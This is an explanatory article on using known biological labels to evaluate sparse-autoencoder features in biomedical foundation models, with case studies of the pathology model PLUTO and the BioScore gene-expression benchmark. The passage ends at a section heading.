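# Known biological labels as ground truth for judging interpretability methods in biomedical models

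## Scoring learned features against known biology

Biomedical AI models take in tissue images, protein sequences, the gene activity of single cells, or DNA, and represent them internally as long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers stand for. A common test in biology compares a quantity inside the model with something biologists already count or catalogue. For example, researchers might measure the quantity for many tissue images and check whether it tracks the number of plasma cells (immune cells that make antibodies) in each image. If the two agree, the researchers conclude that this part of the model has a biological meaning. How well supported that conclusion is depends on the score, the origin of the biological labels, and exactly what the researchers claim.

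### Foundation models and their embeddings

Most of these models are foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train once on extensive unlabelled data and then reuse for many tasks. Developers typically train a protein foundation model to predict hidden amino acids, without giving it labels for what each protein does.

For each input, or each part of one, the network produces an embedding, which is a list of numbers. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examines the pathology model PLUTO, which turns a patch of 224 by 224 pixels into 384 numbers. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) examines the small version of the protein model ESM-2, which produces 320 numbers for every amino acid. Later tasks, such as telling one tumour type from another, start from these numbers rather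 than the raw image or sequence.

It is usually hard to interpret an embedding by finding what raises each number, because a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a unit is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

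One explanation is superposition. A list of 384 numbers has room for only 384 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, a network can give each concept its own direction, with slight interference when two of them occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in tiny networks that had to store five synthetic features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when all five were always present, but stored more than two when the features were rare. The researchers cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

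Superposition may not be the only reason neurons mix concepts. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron that helps predict which of four equally likely words comes next. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one word and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that mixes concepts, even without superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers fit to the embeddings of the first, leaving the first unchanged. It rewrites each embedding as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder first turns the embedding $x$ into a longer list of feature activations:

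$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Here $W_e$ is a table of weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the embedding by adding up fixed directions $d_i$, one for each feature, in proportion to the activations:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

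$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the embedding and its rebuilt copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than the embedding has dimensions could copy its input and separate nothing. With it, training favors a set of directions of which a few suffice for any one input. The network could still reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by fixing the length of the directions.

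The penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, including the ones that matter. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaces it with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs only its reconstruction term. Several biological studies use TopK or a close variant.

Neither loss measures what features mean, so an autoencoder can reconstruct embeddings well and still miss the structure researchers wanted to find. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction from a survey of 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They cite an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features, where a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them at $k = 20$ but only 23.4% at $k = 50$. Even a decent autoencoder may split one concept across several features,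 or let a specialised feature take over part of a general one, so an inactive feature does not prove that the concept is absent.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether their autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them. Researchers who study language models often use a second language model instead, first to describe a feature and then to try to predict where it will fire. Biology's measurements and catalogues seem to offer a firmer reference.

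### Where the test came from

The test itself is older than sparse autoencoders. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to know whether single units in image-recognition networks stood for things that people have names for. They merged five image collections, in most of which people had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, into one reference set called Broden. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of all image locations. They then treated the region above the threshold, $M$, as the unit's attempt to outline a concept, and compared it with the labelled region, $L$, by intersection over union:

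$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The sums run over the images. A perfect outline scores 1, and the researchers counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. The activation threshold limits how high a unit can score. A unit that may mark only 0.5% of locations cannot score above 0.05 on a concept that fills 10% of them, so the 0.04 cut-off is less lenient than it sounds. Other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

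Bau and colleagues tested whether any direction would match some concept when there were over a thousand to choose from. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them, a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly. No information was lost, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. In the last of the five layers they examined, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the method's labels, because Broden had too few words for the simple colours and textures that units respond to there.

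Pathology had no equivalent of Broden. The closest thing was a set of human-interpretable features (HIFs) that Diao, Wang and colleagues (2021) described in *Human-interpretable image features derived from densely mapped cancer pathology slides*. HIFs are measurements that a pathologist can read and check, such as the density of lymphocytes (a class of immune cell) in cancer tissue or the area of dead tissue on a slide. The team wanted to use them to predict molecular traits of tumours, not to interpret a foundation model.

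Pathologists placed more than 1.4 million points on individual cells and outlined more than 200,000 regions of tissue. Diao and colleagues used these annotations to train two image networks for each of five cancer types, one to mark tissue and one to mark cells. Three pathologists checked the resulting maps for systematic errors, the wider group added annotations where the networks did badly, and training resumed. The networks then mapped 2,826 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and the researchers computed 607 human-interpretable features (HIFs) by counting and measuring what the maps showed. Of the HIFs, 56 are counts and densities of cells, 208 describe proportions and proximity (such as how many lymphocytes lie within 80 micrometres of a fibroblast), 180 describe how cells cluster, and 163 describe the area, architecture and shape of tissue regions.

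A HIF therefore has a plain meaning, but its value is the output of a neural network. To test that output, Diao and colleagues compared the networks' cell counts in each of 250 small frames with the median of five pathologists' counts. The correlation was above 0.8 for cancer cells and lymphocytes but only about 0.4 to 0.7 for plasma cells, macrophages and fibroblasts. Pathologists agreed with one another about as well as the networks agreed with them, so the weaker correlations are due more to the difficulty of the task than to the networks. Macrophages are hard to recognise under the standard stain, and in some stomach tumours the networks mistook smooth muscle cells for fibroblasts. Because the pathologists' counts of the harder cell types are themselves imprecise, a feature that followed the true number of plasma cells perfectly would still correlate imperfectly with the count. Outsiders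 also cannot easily recheck the labels. *Pathologist-interpretable breast cancer subtyping and stratification from AI-inferred nuclear features*, which reuses all 607 HIFs, notes that the features are public but the annotations behind them remain proprietary.

### The scores

When the reference is a quantity, such as a cell count, the usual score is the Pearson correlation. If $a_n$ is the feature's activation on input $n$, $c_n$ is the reference value, and a bar marks an average over all inputs, then

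$$r = \frac{\sum_n (a_n - \bar{a})(c_n - \bar{c})}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_n - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_n (c_n - \bar{c})^2}}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1 and is highest when a feature rises and falls in proportion to the concept. Extreme inputs affect it the most.

Many catalogues record only whether a concept is present or absent, such as whether a stretch of protein binds zinc. Researchers then choose a threshold above which the feature counts as on, and sort the inputs into true positives ($TP$, feature on and concept present), false positives ($FP$, feature on and concept absent) and false negatives ($FN$, feature off and concept present).

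$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the fraction of a feature's activations that fall where the concept is present, recall is the fraction of the concept's instances on which the feature fires, and F1 is high only when both are high. Suppose a feature fires on 100 image patches, 80 of which contain plasma cells, in a collection where 400 patches contain them. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.2, so its F1 is 0.32, well below their plain average of 0.5. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the same overlap on a different scale, with $F_1 = 2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1 + \mathrm{IoU})$, so an IoU cut-off of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of just under 0.08.

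Gene-set enrichment serves for models of gene activity, where a feature comes with a list of the genes it responds to most and the reference is a list of genes that work together, called a pathway. In its commonest form it asks how often a random list would overlap the pathway as much as the feature's list does. With $N$ genes in all, $K$ in the pathway, $n$ in the feature's list and $k$ in both,

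$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

A small $p$ means that an overlap this large would be unlikely by chance, but the overlap can still be modest. If a pathway contains 100 of 20,000 genes and a feature's list contains 50, the expected overlap by chance is 0.25 genes. An overlap of five has a probability of about five in a million, yet 45 of the feature's 50 genes lie outside the pathway. Shared membership in a pathway also doesn't show which gene controls which. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found plenty of pathway structure in two single-cell models, but responses specific to the right target genes for only 3 of 48 gene-controlling proteins.

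Searching widely enough inflates all of these scores, because among thousands of features and hundreds of concepts, some pair will fit by accident. Researchers can correct $p$ for the number of comparisons, or, as Simon and Zou did, pick the best pairs on one half of the data and score them on the other half.

### What a good score can mean

Suppose a feature correlates well with the number of plasma cells. At least four claims might seem to follow:

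1. The model's embeddings contain information about plasma cells.
2. One feature tracks plasma cells.
3. That feature tracks nothing else.
4. The model uses the feature to produce its output.

Researchers usually test whether an embedding contains information about a concept by training a probe, a simple supervised model that predicts the concept from the whole embedding. A successful probe does not show that any single feature tracks the concept, because the probe may combine many directions. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) make this point about models that predict gene expression from tissue images. In the experiment by Bau and colleagues, rotating a layer removed most of the single-unit matches but preserved all of the layer's information. A poor score for every feature therefore does not show that the model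 lacks the information.

A correlation or an F1 score measures how well a feature tracks one concept. Checking whether it also tracks others requires its scores on those concepts, especially ones that occur in the same places. For example, different kinds of immune cells gather in the same regions of a tumour, so a feature that responded to inflamed tissue in general would correlate with each of them. Vilars and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when a feature tracks other cell types more closely than the overlap between cell types can explain. Even with this penalty, the scores cannot rule out that the feature tracks something that was not tested.

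No comparison with labels, however good, can show that the model uses a feature. For that, researchers have to intervene. The usual way is ablation: they switch the feature off and measure how the output changes. Cunningham and colleagues did this with a language-model feature that responded to apostrophes, and the prediction that dropped most was the letter "s", as one would expect from words like "let's". The edit needs some care, because an autoencoder never rebuilds an embedding perfectly, and swapping in the rebuilt copy does damage of its own. The cleaner procedure keeps the original embedding and changes only the one feature's contribution, from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ (zero, for ablation):

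$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i$$

Ablation can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a pathway that was inactive before the edit, so the experiment succeeded without revealing how the model normally works. The opposite error can occur when two pathways do the same job, because removing one changes nothing even though the model uses it.

We therefore need two terms. Biological match is agreement between an explanation and known biology. Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model uses, whether or not that is good biology. For example, a tumour classifier might rely on the ink that pathologists use to mark suspicious areas. An explanation that highlights the ink would be faithful but have no biological match, while one that highlights misshapen nuclei would match biology very well but be unfaithful.

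What researchers must hold fixed depends on whether they are ranking models or interpretability methods. To rank models, they need the same inputs, reference and autoencoder recipe, including the number of candidates. Vilars and colleagues used the same recipe for every model they compared, but because embeddings differ in length, it yielded between 6,144 and 20,480 features per model. More features mean more chance matches, so they merged each model's features into 3,000 groups before scoring. To rank interpretability methods, such as autoencoder features against raw units, researchers need the same model, layer, inputs and labels, and the same procedure for picking the best match. The number of candidates is hard to hold fixed here because a sparse autoencoder is designed to offer more features than the model has units, and a bare count of matches will favour it for that reason alone.

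Single features should be ranked only against others from the same model and autoencoder, scored on the same inputs with the same threshold rule. Preferably, they should also be scored against the same concept, because high scores are easier to get for common concepts. A useless feature that is always on gets an F1 of 0.67 for a concept present in half the inputs, but only 0.02 for one present in 1% of them.

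### Circular and incomplete labels

A label is circular if it is not independent of the model, method or data that researchers use it to judge. Errors shared by the label and what it is used to judge then count as agreement. Le and colleagues compared their features with cell counts that another machine-learning model produced from the same images. If both models mistook smooth muscle for fibroblasts, the correlation would go up.

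Reference labels are incomplete when they miss true instances, leave out whole concepts, or are coarser or finer than the feature. A feature scored against such labels loses marks even when it is right. Simon and Zou found a feature that fired on what looked like a Nudix box, a short protein motif, in a protein for which their reference database listed none. A second database did list the motif there.

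## Cell counts as the reference in a pathology model

PathAI, a Boston company that makes image-analysis software for pathology, built the foundation model PLUTO. Its researchers tried to work out what PLUTO's features mean by using cell counts from PathExplore, which PathAI also built, as the reference. The reference has only five counts, so the study is convenient for checking how much a good correlation can prove.

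The claims became stronger between versions. In July 2024, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) presented "a preliminary investigation" in *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*. A workshop version by Le and colleagues later that year reported associations between autoencoder features and HIFs. The 2025 version, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, calls the features "interpretable and monosemantic", but discusses the limits of sparse autoencoders and concludes that complete monosemanticity needs more work.

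### What the researchers found

Le and colleagues trained an autoencoder on PLUTO's embeddings of 1.1 million image patches. It has 3,072 features, eight for each of the 384 numbers in an embedding. They then correlated the features with PathExplore's counts of five cell types in slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). The table gives the best feature for each cell type and its squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in the count that a straight-line fit accounts for.

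| Cell type | Best correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells | 0.70 | 49% |
| Lymphocytes | 0.63 | 40% |
| Macrophages | 0.38 | 14% |
| Cancer cells | 0.37 | 14% |
| Fibroblasts | 0.21 | 4% |

The best of PLUTO's 384 raw dimensions reached a correlation of only 0.29 for plasma cells, which explains 8% of the variation. For this cell type, at least, the autoencoder served its purpose by gathering into one feature a signal that no single raw dimension carries well.

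The researchers ran the same kind of analysis on a model trained on ordinary photographs and found no comparable cell-type features, so the features depend on PLUTO's training on tissue. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* also reports that the cell-type features change across PLUTO's successive layers, and that the model eventually becomes robust to non-biological factors such as the type of scanner. This robustness matters for the correlations because hospitals differ in both their scanners and their patients, so a feature that merely identified the scanner could correlate with a cell count. Cell-type features appeared again on slides of skin and head and neck tumours from the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC) collection, a second public dataset.

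The table does not rank cell types by how well PLUTO represents them. The difficulty of counting does not explain the order either, because plasma cells come first in the table and cancer cells fourth, although the networks of Diao and colleagues counted cancer cells better than plasma cells.

Sparsity may be part of the explanation. If a feature is active in 5% of patches and we score it only on whether a cell type is present, its correlation with a cell type found in 10% of patches cannot exceed 0.69. For a cell type found in 80% of patches, the limit is 0.11. Real counts and activations vary in size, so the actual limits differ, but a feature that is usually off can correlate more strongly with rare cell types than with common ones, such as cancer cells and fibroblasts in tumours.

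Cells of one type also do not all look alike. Abel, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *AI powered quantification of nuclear morphology in cancers*, measured nuclei on TCGA slides from breast, lung and prostate tumours. Cancer cells had smaller nuclei in the prostate than in the breast or lung, and fibroblast nuclei separated the three cancers more clearly than the nuclei of any other cell type they examined. They warn that differences in staining and preparation might account for some of this. An autoencoder could reasonably use different features for cells of the same type that look different, and each feature would then match only part of that type's overall count.

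The effect on the score is large. Consider a hypothetical dataset where four tumour types are equally common and have the same distribution of cancer-cell counts, with a standard deviation equal to the mean. A feature that counted cancer cells perfectly in one type and stayed at zero in the others would correlate with the overall count at only 0.38. Le and colleagues found about the same correlation for cancer cells. This similarity doesn't establish that their model splits the count by tumour type, but the example shows that a modest score for the best single feature is compatible with an excellent representation of the cell type. Predicting the count from several features together, or computing the correlation within each tumour type, would help to distinguish a poor representation from one split across features.

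### Where the counts came from

PathExplore works on slides stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard purple and pink dyes of pathology. PathAI's product page lists more than 600 HIFs for each slide. BiopharmaTrend, an industry news site, reports that PathExplore was trained on more than 6.5 million annotations by pathologists on 66,000 slides. The product covered eight cancer types when it launched in April 2023, and PathAI (2024) added six more the following January, including head and neck cancer.

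Abel and colleagues used PathExplore to assign a cell type to each nucleus, after a separate network had found and outlined the nuclei. They describe a different model for each of their three cancers. All three recognise cancer cells, fibroblasts, macrophages, lymphocytes and plasma cells, the same five types as in the PLUTO study. The lung model also recognises granulocytes (another class of immune cell), and the prostate model also recognises smooth muscle cells and the endothelial cells that line blood vessels.

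Abel and colleagues validated these models with a method that Gerardin, Shamshoian and colleagues (2023) developed on melanoma slides in *Improved statistical benchmarking of digital pathology models using pairwise frames evaluation*. Several pathologists annotate the same sampled patches, and the researchers compare how well the model agrees with the pathologists with how well the pathologists agree among themselves. If the two levels are about equal, the model could replace one of the pathologists with little noticeable difference.

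Interchangeability with pathologists is a sensible standard where experts disagree, since no single annotator can serve as the truth. However, a model can meet it while making the mistakes that pathologists typically make, and a model trained on millions of their annotations could have learned those mistakes. If most pathologists overlooked plasma cells in a certain kind of crowded tissue, PathExplore would probably overlook them too, and its validation score would not drop.

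A more direct threat to the labels' independence is that PathExplore may itself use PLUTO. *PLUTO-4* (Padigela, Nofallah et al., 2025) presents a later generation of PLUTO as a backbone for PathAI's products, including PathExplore, and the trade magazine CLP describes a PathExplore release as powered by PLUTO. If researchers used counts from such a release as the reference, they would be comparing a feature of PLUTO's embedding with a quantity that PathExplore had computed from a PLUTO embedding. Some agreement would be almost guaranteed, including agreement on wrong counts.

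PathExplore went on sale in 2023, a year before PathAI published PLUTO, so the counts in the 2024 study may well come from a release that used other networks. Anyone repeating the study with a current release would first need to check whether they did.

### How errors in the counts affect the score

Even without a shared backbone, PLUTO and PathExplore look at the same pixels. Whether that raises or lowers the correlation depends on how their errors are related. Let $r_{ft}$ be the correlation between a feature and the true number of cells, and $r_{ct}$ the correlation between PathExplore's count and the true number. Call whatever part of the feature or the count does not follow the true number its error, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two errors. The correlation that researchers actually observe is

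$$r_{fc} = r_{ft}\,r_{ct} + \rho\sqrt{(1 - r_{ft}^2)(1 - r_{ct}^2)}$$

When the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the observed correlation is the product of the other two, so it is lower than either unless one is perfect. Shared errors add the second term, as these invented cases show.

| Feature and true number | Count and true number | Correlation of errors | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
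| 0.90 | 1.00 | none | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The feature in the last row tracks the true cell count much less closely than the feature in the second row, but it gets a higher score, so a researcher who saw only the right-hand column would pick the wrong feature.

If their errors were independent, the feature and the count would each have to correlate with the true number of plasma cells at 0.70 or better to produce the observed correlation of 0.70 between them. For the harder cell types, including plasma cells, the networks of Diao and colleagues correlated with the pathologists' median count at roughly 0.4 to 0.7. If we assume that the networks and the pathologists' median were equally accurate and erred independently, each correlated with the true number at the square root of that figure, or between 0.63 and 0.84. If the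 networks reached 0.84, a feature would also need to reach 0.84 to produce the observed 0.70, which is demanding but possible. If they reached only 0.63, no feature could produce it without sharing some of the networks' errors.

This comparison is rough because PathExplore was trained on more annotations than the earlier networks and may count plasma cells better, and because correlations depend on how widely the counts vary in a set of images. To settle the matter, pathologists could count plasma cells in a sample of the patches without seeing PathExplore's output. Researchers could then check whether the feature matches PathExplore's counts or the pathologists' more closely where the two differ.

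Two models can make the same errors without sharing code or training data. Abel and colleagues list stain reagents, sample preparation and storage among the things that can affect what an image model measures. If a slide has an unusually dark stain, two separate networks might both misidentify some of its lymphocytes. The comparison with the natural-image model does not rule this out, because a model trained on photographs differs from both PLUTO and PathExplore. It would lack features that track the true number of plasma cells as well as features that track PathExplore's particular misjudgements of tissue.

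An independent reference has to come from something other than the image. Vilars and colleagues use measured gene expression, which also has errors, but those errors don't come from how the stained tissue looks.

### The best of 3,072

The correlation of 0.70 is the highest of 3,072, while the raw embedding's 0.29 is the highest of 384, so part of the gap might come from taking the maximum of a larger set.

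This part is easy to estimate. Between two unrelated quantities measured on $n$ independent samples, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of $m$ independent draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean. The best correlation that luck alone would produce is therefore about

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

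Patches from one slide resemble one another, so the number of slides is a safer value for $n$ than the number of patches. With 1,932 slides, the formula gives 0.09 for 3,072 candidates and 0.08 for 384. The additional candidates raise the value by about 0.01, far less than the observed gap of 0.41.

The same formula can estimate how few independent samples the data would have to contain for chance alone to produce a given best correlation among 3,072 features. For a correlation of 0.70, the answer is about 33. It is hard to believe that 1,932 slides amount to so few independent samples, even if slides from one hospital share a stain and a scanner. For the fibroblast feature, with a correlation of 0.21, the answer is about 360, so chance is still an unlikely explanation, but by a much smaller margin.

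All of this assumes roughly bell-shaped data, which plasma-cell counts probably aren't. If most patches contain no plasma cells and a few contain dozens, a feature that happens to fire on two or three of the crowded patches can correlate fairly well with the counts. A permutation test deals with this problem. Researchers shuffle the counts among the slides, find the best feature again, and repeat this about a thousand times. The distribution of best scores shows how strong a correlation chance alone can produce with these features and counts.

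A larger set of features has another advantage, which shuffling does not measure. PLUTO's embedding may well contain good information about plasma cells, spread over many dimensions. Any 3,072 new directions in the embedding would include some that lie closer to that information than the 384 original ones. Suppose that all the embedding's dimensions combined predict the count perfectly, and that the embedding varies equally in all directions. The best of 3,072 random directions would then correlate with the count at about $\sqrt{2 \ln 3072 / 384}$, or 0.20. Under these assumptions, the autoencoder's correlation of 0.70 is far higher than extra directions alone would produce.

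Real embeddings do not vary equally in all directions, though. If nearly all the variation lay in 50 of them, the same estimate would be 0.57, and the autoencoder's advantage would look much less impressive. The estimate depends on the actual embedding, so the proper control is to draw 3,072 random directions, apply the autoencoder's zero cut-off, and score the best one. Without this control, we know that the autoencoder found a better plasma-cell feature than any raw dimension, but not how much of the improvement comes from learning and how much from having eight times as many directions.

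The CPTAC slides could help check whether the plasma-cell feature was selected by chance, depending on how researchers use them. In the strict procedure, researchers pick the feature on TCGA slides and score that same feature on CPTAC slides. If they instead search all 3,072 features again on the CPTAC slides, the best match could again be due to chance.

None of these controls would detect a feature that represents inflamed tissue in general, because it would correlate with the plasma-cell and lymphocyte counts on every collection of slides. The autoencoder may have dozens of features for tissue patterns that accompany plasma cells, and picking the feature with the highest correlation selects whichever pattern accompanies them most consistently.

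One way to check is to hold the lymphocyte count fixed. If a feature correlates at $r_{fp}$ with plasma cells and $r_{fl}$ with lymphocytes, and the two counts correlate with each other at $r_{pl}$, the correlation with plasma cells that remains is

$$r_{fp \cdot l} = \frac{r_{fp} - r_{fl}\,r_{pl}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{fl}^2)(1 - r_{pl}^2)}}$$

With invented values of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, the result is 0.46. Such a feature would carry information about plasma cells beyond what lymphocytes account for, though less than its uncorrected score suggests. A result near zero would mean that lymphocytes, or inflammation in general, explain the match. However, if PathExplore's lymphocyte count is noisy, holding it fixed removes only part of the influence of the actual lymphocytes.

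### Whether a feature has one meaning

Le and colleagues also wanted to know whether their features respond to a single cell type. They used entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread over several categories. Divide a feature's association with the five cell types into shares $p_1$ to $p_5$ that add up to 1. Then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log_{10} p_i$$

The entropy is 0 when one cell type has the whole share and highest, at $\log_{10} 5$ or about 0.70, when all five have equal shares. Le and colleagues report 0.42 for the autoencoder and 0.65 for the raw embedding, so the autoencoder is more selective.

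If the shares are proportional to the sizes of the correlations, a feature that correlates at 0.70 with plasma cells, 0.17 with lymphocytes, 0.05 with macrophages and 0.04 with each of the other two types has an entropy of 0.42. A feature with correlations of 0.29, 0.20, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 has an entropy of 0.65. Raising 10 to the power of the entropy gives the number of cell types that would produce the same value if the feature responded to them equally, which is 2.6 for the autoencoder and 4.5 for the raw embedding. The autoencoder's entropy of 0.42 is a clear improvement but still far from one cell type per feature. It fits the 2025 version's remarks about incomplete monosemanticity better than its description of the features as monosemantic.

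Low entropy is also an imperfect target, because even a perfectly specific feature can't reach zero in tissue where cell types mix. For example, a feature might respond only to plasma cells, with some random noise, and correlate with them at 0.70. If plasma-cell and lymphocyte counts correlate at 0.5, the feature will correlate with lymphocytes at 0.35 simply because the two cell types occur together. Even if its correlations with the other three types are zero, its entropy is 0.28. The lowest possible entropy also differs from one cell type to another.

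Entropy also doesn't measure how strong the correlations are. Dividing all five by ten leaves their shares unchanged, so the entropy stays the same. A feature that barely correlates with any of the five cell types can therefore look as selective as the best plasma-cell feature.

A more serious problem is that the reference covers only five cell types. It leaves out granulocytes, smooth muscle and the lining of blood vessels, which some of PathExplore's models recognise. It also leaves out everything about a cell except its type. Abel and colleagues computed 30 measurements of nuclear size, shape, colour and texture for each cell type on a slide, and found that tumours whose cancer nuclei vary more in size tend to have more unstable genomes. A PLUTO feature for irregular cancer nuclei would interest pathologists, but it might correlate only weakly with the number of cancer cells. A feature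 for how cells are arranged might also correlate weakly with cell counts, since a tight cluster of lymphocytes and a thin scatter can have the same count.

Some of the features that Le and colleagues describe do not concern cells. One responds to anthracotic pigment, which is inhaled black carbon dust that lodges in the lungs. Others respond to ink on the slide or to blur. The five cell counts cannot confirm what these features mean, so someone has to judge by looking at the images. Features for ink and blur are still worth finding, because researchers could use them to check whether a tumour classifier built on PLUTO depends on ink or blur. PathAI now tries to keep such material out of training, and for PLUTO-4, Padigela and colleagues excluded regions with pen marks, folds or scanning blur.

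Entropy over five cell types can make a feature with a single meaning look mixed. Suppose a feature responds only to ink, so its correlations with the cell types are close to zero, say 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Its entropy is 0.68, nearly the maximum, and a researcher who relied on that number would class it among the most mixed features in the model.

Pigment can cause the opposite error. Macrophages take up inhaled soot, so a feature that responds to the soot's black pigment might correlate at 0.10 with macrophages and at 0.01 with each of the other four cell types. Its entropy would be 0.43, about the figure Le and colleagues report for the autoencoder. It would look like a weak but fairly selective macrophage feature, although it responds to the pigment rather than the cells.

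## Gene expression from the same tissue as the reference

Vilars and colleagues' benchmark, BioScore, takes its reference from RNA measurements of gene activity in the same tissue section, instead of from cell counts like PathAI's. This avoids the errors that a pathology model and an image-based cell counter can share. They used BioScore to rank 11 image encoders, the networks that turn image patches into embeddings.

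### Measuring genes on a stained section

When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it, called transcripts. Different cell types use different genes, so some transcripts serve as markers of cell type. Plasma cells, for example, contain many transcripts of the genes MZB1 and JCHAIN. Spatial transcriptomics records where transcripts are in the tissue.

BioScore relies on Xenium, an instrument from 10x Genomics. *High resolution mapping of the tumor microenvironment* (Janesick, Shelansky and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. DNA probes bind to the RNA of a few hundred chosen genes in a thin slice of tissue. Enzymes close each bound probe into a ring and copy it many times, so that its signal is bright enough to see under a microscope. The instrument then adds fluorescent labels in repeated cycles, and the pattern of signals at each point identifies the gene. The tissue survives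 this process, so a laboratory can afterwards stain the same slice with haematoxylin and eosin.

The sections come from a public collection that Giraud-Sauveur, Blampey and colleagues (2026) describe in *STHELAR, a multi-tissue dataset linking spatial transcriptomics and histology*. For 16 of its 31 sections, they corrected the alignment between image and transcripts by hand, typically by matching about 80 points. Vilars and colleagues used 27 sections, both cancerous and healthy, from 13 organs. They used 112,056 patches, each 120 micrometres wide, and excluded patches with fewer than 20 transcripts. Mistakes in outlining cells do not affect the counts, because they counted every transcript inside a patch, whether or not software had assigned it to a cell.

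### From embeddings to 3,000 groups

Vilars and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each encoder's embeddings of 1.29 million patches from 99 slides, which included the 27 scoring sections. Each autoencoder had eight times as many features as the embedding had dimensions, with 64 active per patch on average. The autoencoders received no gene data.

The researchers merged features with similar decoder directions into 3,000 groups, which gave every encoder the same number of candidates. This matters because when they scored all the raw embedding dimensions instead, encoders with longer embeddings tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A group's activation on a patch is the sum of its features' activations divided by the total for all features, so it can fall when other features become more active, even if its own features don't change. Removing the grouping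 changes each encoder's score by at most 0.008.

### Cell identities from published markers

The reference concepts come from CellMarker 3.0, a catalogue of marker genes reported in the scientific literature. Vilars and colleagues kept genes that at least two papers link to the same cell type, and required at least three such genes per list. This left 643 lists, which they call signatures. Each Xenium section measures only about 280 to 5,000 genes, so only 404 signatures had enough genes that were measured in at least one section. Of these, 283 were clearly present in the tissue. Merging signatures with similar maps left 52 cell identities, including regulatory T cells, fat cells and the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas.

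A signature's score in a patch compares the number of transcripts of each marker gene with the number expected in a patch with that much RNA. For a signature of $m$ genes, with $n_i$ transcripts of gene $i$ observed and $e_i$ expected,

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log_2 \frac{n_i + 0.5}{e_i + 0.5}\right)$$

If all three genes of a signature are at four times their expected level (counting the added halves), the score is 2. If one of them is at a quarter instead, the score drops to 0.67. A patch therefore scores highly only when the markers occur together. An identity with several signatures takes the highest of their scores.

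### Matching groups to identities

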